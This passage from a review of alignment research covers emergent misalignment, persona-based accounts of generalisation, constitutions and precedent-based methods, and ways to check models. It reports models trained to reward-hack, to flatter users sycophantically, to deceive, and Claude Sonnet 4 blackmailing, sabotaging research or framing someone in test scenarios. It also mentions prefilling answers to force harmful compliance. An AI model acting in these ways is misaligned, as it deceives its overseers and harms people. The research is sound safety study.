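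Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment differs from a persona because instructing a model to be evil does not produce their pattern of distance and harm. With that instruction, the correlation averaged −0.08 across four models. But it ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, and in one model the instruction produced the same pattern as fine-tuning, so the comparison is weaker evidence against a persona than the average suggests.

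The persona selection model can also be tested against human personality. If models select from humanlike characters, training one trait should change others in the way that traits go together in people. Hunter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between the predicted and measured changes. Some results were the opposite of those predicted. For instance, training on cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests. Hunter and colleagues call the persona selection model "directionally correct" but far from exhaustive.

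### Testing the persona explanation by intervention

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a more specific version, in which every model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in all contexts, and each system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) adds a local persona. If so, training that changes the default persona should affect behaviour in every context, while training that changes only a local persona should affect behaviour only under its prompt.

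To test this, they trained two small models on four behaviours, each under 15 different system prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' wrong answers (sycophancy) and writing programs that pass visible tests without solving the task (reward hacking). They measured how narrowly each behaviour generalised:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

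Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It then mentioned them 56.0 percent of the time under that prompt and 39.4 percent of the time under others, a difference of 16.6 percentage points.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's average activations from their values with no added system prompt. Prompts that moved the activations further produced narrower generalisation, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

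In one of the interventions that followed, they used unrelated web text to train a model to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no added prompt. They then taught it the behaviours under the playful prompt. For comparison, they matched responses under that prompt to those under other personas, or matched responses under two unrelated prompts to each other.

| First stage of training | Distance from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: sycophancy | Narrowness: reward hacking |
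|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful matched to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful matched to "amnesiac" | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Playful matched to "angel" | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Playful matched to "competitor" | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| "Echo" matched to "amnesiac" | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching the playful prompt to the default made all three behaviours spread most widely, as the theory predicts. But goblins still appeared mostly under their prompt even when the distance was almost zero. In the last row, sycophancy spread more widely although the distance had hardly changed, so nearly half the effect on sycophancy might come from additional training of any kind.

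A second intervention instead reduced generalisation to other prompts. While teaching the model the goblin habit under "You are a helpful assistant", Zhao and colleagues penalised it for changing its responses when it had no added prompt. The goblin rate fell from 39.4 to 4.5 percent under other prompts and rose slightly, to 61.0 percent, under the training prompt. The same kind of penalty cut reward hacking learned by trial and error from 42–55 percent to at most 0.2 percent and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

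These are real causal effects, but the other two explanations could account for many of them. The "distance from the default persona" is a distance between activations in two contexts, so a similarity account would also predict the correlation if most test prompts lie close to the default. The penalty works much like a set of contrasting examples because it gives the model cases without goblins, so "always mention goblins" no longer fits what it has learned from. Simply adding the model's own earlier responses to the training data worked equally well.

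The experiments also measure whether one behaviour spreads to new prompts, whereas in emergent misalignment, training on one behaviour produces different ones. Zhao and colleagues' results make it plausible that something shared across contexts carries a learned behaviour, but they do not show that a model trained on insecure code has inferred a malicious author. A direct test would keep the flawed code the same, vary only what the surrounding text implies about its author's character, and check whether the model's misbehaviour changes accordingly. The educational control is a first step towards this test.

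### The same training on different checkpoints

All three explanations suggest that how far a behaviour spreads depends on both the examples and the starting model. In September 2026, Wen and colleagues showed how much the starting model can matter. They applied the same insecure-code training to versions of OLMo3 saved during pretraining, called checkpoints, and measured the probability each assigned to misaligned answers to general questions. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect changed direction repeatedly as pretraining went on.

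Ordinary benchmark scores stayed stable, as they did during OLMo3's sudden changes on simple sums. The last few updates before each checkpoint do not seem to explain the jumps, since one more training step barely changed results on the researchers' other tests of generalisation. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the internal representations linking insecure code to wider misbehaviour break down and recover during pretraining.

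Other studies found more agreement between models. In Ye and colleagues' collection, 72 percent of the datasets produced their side effect in all five other models. Hunter and colleagues found that the best predictor of a model's side effects was the result of the same training on other models, with a correlation of 0.71. Testing a dataset on one model therefore gives useful evidence about its effect on another, but the other model still needs to be tested. Each model also needs more than one training run, as Schreiber and Goldstein's three inconsistent models show.

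A checker who asks only standard questions could miss some misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three remedies used in commercial training reduced misalignment, but some still appeared in response to particular cues in the prompt, including harmless ones.

Simple tests may help to choose a good checkpoint. Wen and colleagues picked one checkpoint that had resisted superficial patterns in several simple tasks and one that had not. They gave both the same further training, then tried to make them comply with harmful requests by writing the first words of the answer. The first resisted 53 percent of the time and the second 21 percent.

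### Asking the model what it learned

A checker who doesn't know which broader criterion to look for could ask the model. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code that did not describe it as insecure. The models could still say, "The code I write is insecure". Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the model draws on facts from its training that are not in the prompt.

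Wen and colleagues used a version with a definite right answer. They trained a model on many short programs that call an unknown function, ydmsm1, along with each program's output. One program sets x to −46 and prints 17 + ydmsm1(x), which is −40. The function must therefore turn −46 into −57, perhaps by subtracting 11. After training, the model has to say what ydmsm1 does. In a similar task, the model learns an unnamed city's distances from other cities and has to name the city.

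A correct answer is good evidence that the model has combined its examples into something more general, because none of them states the function or the city. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a model might use the function correctly without being able to describe it. The ability also appeared and disappeared between checkpoints, much as emergent misalignment did, so one checkpoint's failure to give the answer is little evidence of what the model has learned.

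Hunter and colleagues cite a finding that emergently misaligned models are aware of their misalignment. Their self-reports would be very useful to a checker, but the training that caused the misalignment may also make those reports less reliable. GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code became more deceptive, so it may not describe itself honestly.

Terry gave the sports models some of their more extreme answers and asked them to explain each one 50 times. For a score of 1 out of 9 on gay marriage, the Southern model sometimes defended the low score, sometimes said it should have been a 9, and sometimes called marriage equality "a basic human right". Because Terry had inserted the answer, the model may have been explaining a number it would rarely have chosen. The original model nearly always gave a coherent justification, but it was usually a stock one about having no personal opinions, so a coherent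 explanation is not necessarily true.

Models are also poor at predicting what training will do to them. Hunter and colleagues asked three models how training them on one trait would change another. The models got the direction right 60 percent of the time, and for Qwen3.5-9B the correlation between predicted and measured changes was only 0.23. Claude Opus 5.5, which had no access to the models' internals, did slightly better than the models themselves.

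An outside reader of the training data may therefore be at least as useful as the model. Ye and colleagues asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read datasets and choose a side effect of each from a list of eight. The researchers were right 63 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 86 percent. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, because many datasets had several side effects. When only the effect that each dataset was designed to produce counted as correct, the researchers scored 21 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 57 percent and guessing 12.5 percent.

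Predictions and self-reports can both be wrong, but a checker can test either. If a model trained on insecure code produces a self-report that it would also give dangerous medical advice, the checker can compare the model's answers to medical questions with those of a copy trained on secure code.

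## Proposals to align AI with decided cases

Fine-tuning on narrow examples can change a model's behaviour far beyond them, so developers who train a model on good conduct also have to worry about which criterion it learns. They can influence this by writing the criterion down. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model learns from judgements about how well answers follow a list of written principles.

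The principles can be very general. Caputo describes an experiment that used a single principle, roughly "do what is good for humanity". The resulting model recognised harmful answers better than one trained on human feedback, but the researchers warned that such a principle leaves the AI to decide what "good for humanity" means. Some researchers therefore want to guide AI systems with decided cases, instead of principles or alongside them.

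### Building a repository of cases

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed a four-step procedure and illustrated it with requests for legal advice. Each case is a question someone might ask an AI system, together with judgements about which kinds of answer are appropriate.

1. **Collect seed cases.** The researchers gathered 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company sells user data, shows advertisements and asks what the company's legal strategy should be.
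2. **Find the dimensions that matter.** In six workshops, 20 legal experts considered five kinds of response: a content warning, a refusal, general advice, a specific answer and a follow-up question. They then explained what their preferences depended on. For the game company, this included where it operates, whether minors play its games and whether its advertisers also collect data.
3. **Generate variants.** GPT-4 rewrites a seed case along one dimension. In one variant the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it for themselves, and in a third they share it with the company.
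4. **Collect judgements.** Members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each response would be. They can also edit cases that are unclear.

If people's ratings change between the second and third variants, data sharing probably matters to them. Comparisons with the seed case are less reliable because GPT-4 changed the owner's question as well as the advertisers' conduct. The owner originally asked about legal strategy in general, but all three variants ask specifically about privacy, advertising rules and user consent.

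Feng and colleagues were still looking for a way to tell when a repository has enough judgements and corrections. When Caputo wrote about the project, the team had not yet used a repository to train a language model.

### Deciding by retrieved precedents

In *Case Law Grounding*, two members of the team, Chen and Zhang (2025), also tested a method that leaves a model's weights unchanged. It uses past decisions to settle new cases in three steps.

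1. **Retrieve.** A program represents the text of each case as a list of numbers and finds the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. **Select.** A person or a language model marks each retrieved case as a precedent, or as one that does not apply because of an important difference.
3. **Decide.** The selected precedents determine the decision in the new case.

Chen and Zhang compared decisions made with precedents to decisions made from written guidelines, using 95 human participants and, separately, language models. One task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The other was to rate the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5 as a particular group of people would. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents.

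| Community or group | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: had seen toxic posts but not been a target | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Toxicity: had seen them and been a target | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| Reddit: Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| Reddit: Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| Reddit: AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |

The human participants also gave their own final decision, which did not have to follow the precedents they had selected. In the first four groups, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made from guidelines. Reading the precedents therefore did not help people much, and most of the benefit of precedents in those groups seems to have come from letting them determine the answer. For AmItheAsshole, however, free decisions were 20 points more accurate than decisions made from guidelines.

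The selection step's contribution is less clear. A vote among all 15 retrieved cases would be plain exemplar-based generalisation. Chen and Zhang plot the results of such a vote but base their main conclusions on the comparison with guidelines.

That comparison favours precedents in one respect, because a particular group's past ratings show how it rates posts and a general guideline on toxicity does not. The new cases also came from the same datasets as the precedents, so the experiment did not test the unfamiliar situations that matter most for alignment. In Yao and colleagues' study, where a written policy defined the right answer, similar cases made models less reliable. Whether precedents help may depend on whether a written rule or past practice defines the right answer.

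The selected precedents determine the answer, so a checker can see exactly which cases produced it and what the answer would be if one of them had gone the other way. But the record doesn't show why the model treated a case as applicable, because Chen and Zhang left out written arguments to save work.

### Which similarities will the model use?

Caputo accepts much of the argument for cases. A model told to be "just" applies whatever meaning it has learned for the word, which developers can't easily predict. Decided cases give the word a more definite meaning. They also let people agree on an outcome without agreeing on the reason, which Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". For example, people may agree that an online service should treat minors differently, some because children are easy to exploit and others because parents should decide.

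Caputo argues that nothing in the current method shows which similarities a model will extrapolate from. If the variants differ only in the users' ages, a model may learn that age matters, but it learns nothing about dimensions that nobody varied. Revealing every relevant dimension could require covering almost all possible cases, which Caputo considers infeasible.

Caputo also draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that different practices can serve the same value. For example, people disagree about whether piety requires removing or wearing a head covering during prayer. A learner given both kinds of case would have trouble finding what they have in common unless it had also learned the value behind them.

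Caputo therefore proposes combining cases with principles. Anthropic had earlier gathered suggestions from about 1,000 people and reduced them to 75 principles. In Caputo's version, people would choose a principle such as fairness, and a language model would generate cases where that principle might apply. People would then decide the cases and could explain their decisions. If people who had chosen different principles reached the same decision, it would become a fixed point for the model. Higher-order principles would settle conflicts, for instance by giving majority opinion less weight when basic rights are at stake.

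Caputo would also drop the experts' dimensions, because experts may overlook what other groups care about. That would make the cases more representative but could make them harder to learn from. If a generator changes several things at once and the decision changes, it is unclear which change mattered, as with Bench-Capon's type A refusals. Adding the public's dimensions to the experts' list might be better. Caputo's proposals are untested, and he says experiments are needed to find out which would work.

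### Preferences without reasons

Much alignment training uses a simpler kind of case, in which an annotator sees two answers to a question and marks the better one. Inverse constitutional AI tries to infer principles from these preferences. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different principles can fit the same preference.

In one example, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers say that the model does not understand and ask for clarification. The annotator prefers the longer one, which names the two puzzling words, but gives tone as the reason. The shorter answer asks the user to rephrase the question in English, which seems dismissive. Without the annotator's written explanation, a reader would naturally infer that answers should be more detailed.

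Bell and colleagues use a language model to turn such explanations into principles. They group similar principles, summarise each group and keep the ones that best predict people's preferences. They also add principles from general statements about how AI should behave. Everyday comparisons rarely involve dangers that current models already avoid, so a collection of ordinary cases can leave out an important principle.

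Survey participants strongly preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from preferences alone. This doesn't show that the constitution would help a checker predict what a model trained on it will do. Models trained on the two constitutions got similar benchmark scores, although the one trained on the new constitution emphasized ethics and safety more.

### Explaining principles to a model

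AI companies have also moved towards giving models reasons. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic announced that it had replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it kept firm rules for some high-stakes matters.

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

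The argument for this approach is that a reason can apply to situations nobody foresaw, and nobody can write an example for every situation. Similarly, in Horty's theory, a precedent with a stated reason settles more new cases than an outcome alone. But his reasons are exact sets of factors, and "care" is far less precise, so a checker may know that a model should act with care and still be unable to tell what it should do.

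Examples can make a value more precise if they are difficult enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. If honesty, care and harm minimisation all favour the same answer, the example doesn't show what to do when they conflict.

Publishing a specification does not ensure that models follow it. OpenAI has admitted that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

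### Comparing examples with reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared training on good behaviour alone with training that also included reasons for it. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then trained copies of it on different data.

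| Additional training data | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI does not misbehave | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that data | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

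The AI behaved well in all the training dilemmas, so the large difference between the second and third rows must come from something else in the responses. Ethical reasoning is a plausible explanation. But the better responses were generated with added instructions, such as to be transparent and leave final decisions to humans, which were removed before training. These instructions may have changed more than the reasoning. A stricter experiment would keep the actions identical and vary only the reasons, with irrelevant reasons as a control.

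Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but did not improve results on a broader set of tests, so the original test became a worse guide for anyone checking the model's general behaviour. The advice data improved both results, even though it put the user in the dilemma instead of the AI and contained only about 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the largest set of dilemmas.

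In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. Their overall impression is that teaching principles and demonstrating good behaviour work best together.

A model can also learn what a constitution requires of "Claude" without fully applying it to itself. After this training, models answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often in a scenario that gave the AI a different name. A checker should therefore test a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge of the constitution.

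*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a more systematic way to measure how training on one value affects others. The researchers train models on one value at a time and measure how far they then follow a wide range of other values. They record the results in a table, where G(v₁, v₂) is the effect of training on value v₁ on adherence to value v₂, and use it to test methods for predicting these effects before training. This approach could help developers anticipate side effects, but only for values that someone has listed.

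### How many requirements are enough?

Developers can rarely write down everything they want from a model, but they can often write many partial requirements. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) ask when a model that meets some of these requirements will also meet the rest. Their framework, Aligned-PAC, extends "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a standard theory of learning from examples.

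Each requirement has three parts: a loss ℓ that measures how badly a model does, a distribution D of situations, and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable average loss. If T is the distribution of all the requirements, the aim is to find a model h that minimises the probability of violating one drawn at random:

P₍ℓ,D,τ₎∼T [ Eₓ∼D ℓ(h, x) > τ ]

Bench-Capon's dedicated test sets fit this framework well. One requirement might limit errors to 2 percent of claims that depend only on age, and another might set the same limit for claims that depend only on distance and patient type. A model either meets a requirement or does not, so excellent results on one cannot make up for failure on another, whereas an ordinary accuracy score allows this, as it did for Bench-Capon's networks.

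Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open the general question of how many requirements a learner must see in training. A standard calculation gives an answer for a simple case. Suppose a learner chooses one of 256 rules, can check each requirement exactly, and finds a rule that meets all the requirements used in training. To be 95 percent sure that this rule meets at least 90 percent of all requirements, the learner must train on (ln 256 + ln 20)/0.1, or about 86, requirements. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, the same formula gives more than 100 billion requirements. Real models presumably need far fewer, but this formula cannot be used to calculate how many.

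Checking a finished model is much easier, because the number of models that training could have produced no longer matters. The checker draws n new requirements at random, tests each on k new examples, and accepts the model only if it passes them all. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that the following numbers are enough, rounded up:

n = 2 ln(1/δ)/ε and k = ln 2/(2γ²)

Here ε is the share of requirements the checker will let a model seriously violate, γ is how far above the threshold a loss must be to count as serious, and δ is the acceptable risk of passing a bad model. If ε and δ are both 0.05 and γ is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the checker needs 120 requirements with 35 examples each. A model that seriously violates more than 5 percent of all requirements then has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. If the developers use the results to improve the model, the checker needs new requirements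 for the next test.

The guarantee covers only the kinds of requirement that the checker might draw. If nobody has thought of the condition on patient type, a model can pass every test and still ignore it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest using an AI agent to propose requirements, but note that it may overlook the same things as the model under test.

### Using reasons and cases together

A checker can use reasons to choose what to vary in a test, and decided cases as correct answers to compare with the model's. Suppose a model should answer the game company cautiously because children play its games. The answer should become less cautious if all the players are adults, but stay the same if the company makes quizzes for children instead of games. People can then judge these variants to provide the correct answers. If their judgements don't fit the reason, the developers may need to revise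 it.

Using both decided cases and reasons therefore seems better than using either alone, provided that developers keep some of the judged variants out of training. The experiments so far mostly measure whether a model behaves well or agrees with past decisions, not whether anyone can predict what it will do. To test predictability directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on decided cases, another on reasons and a third on both. They could then give checkers each copy's training material and count how often the checkers correctly predict that copy's decisions in new cases.
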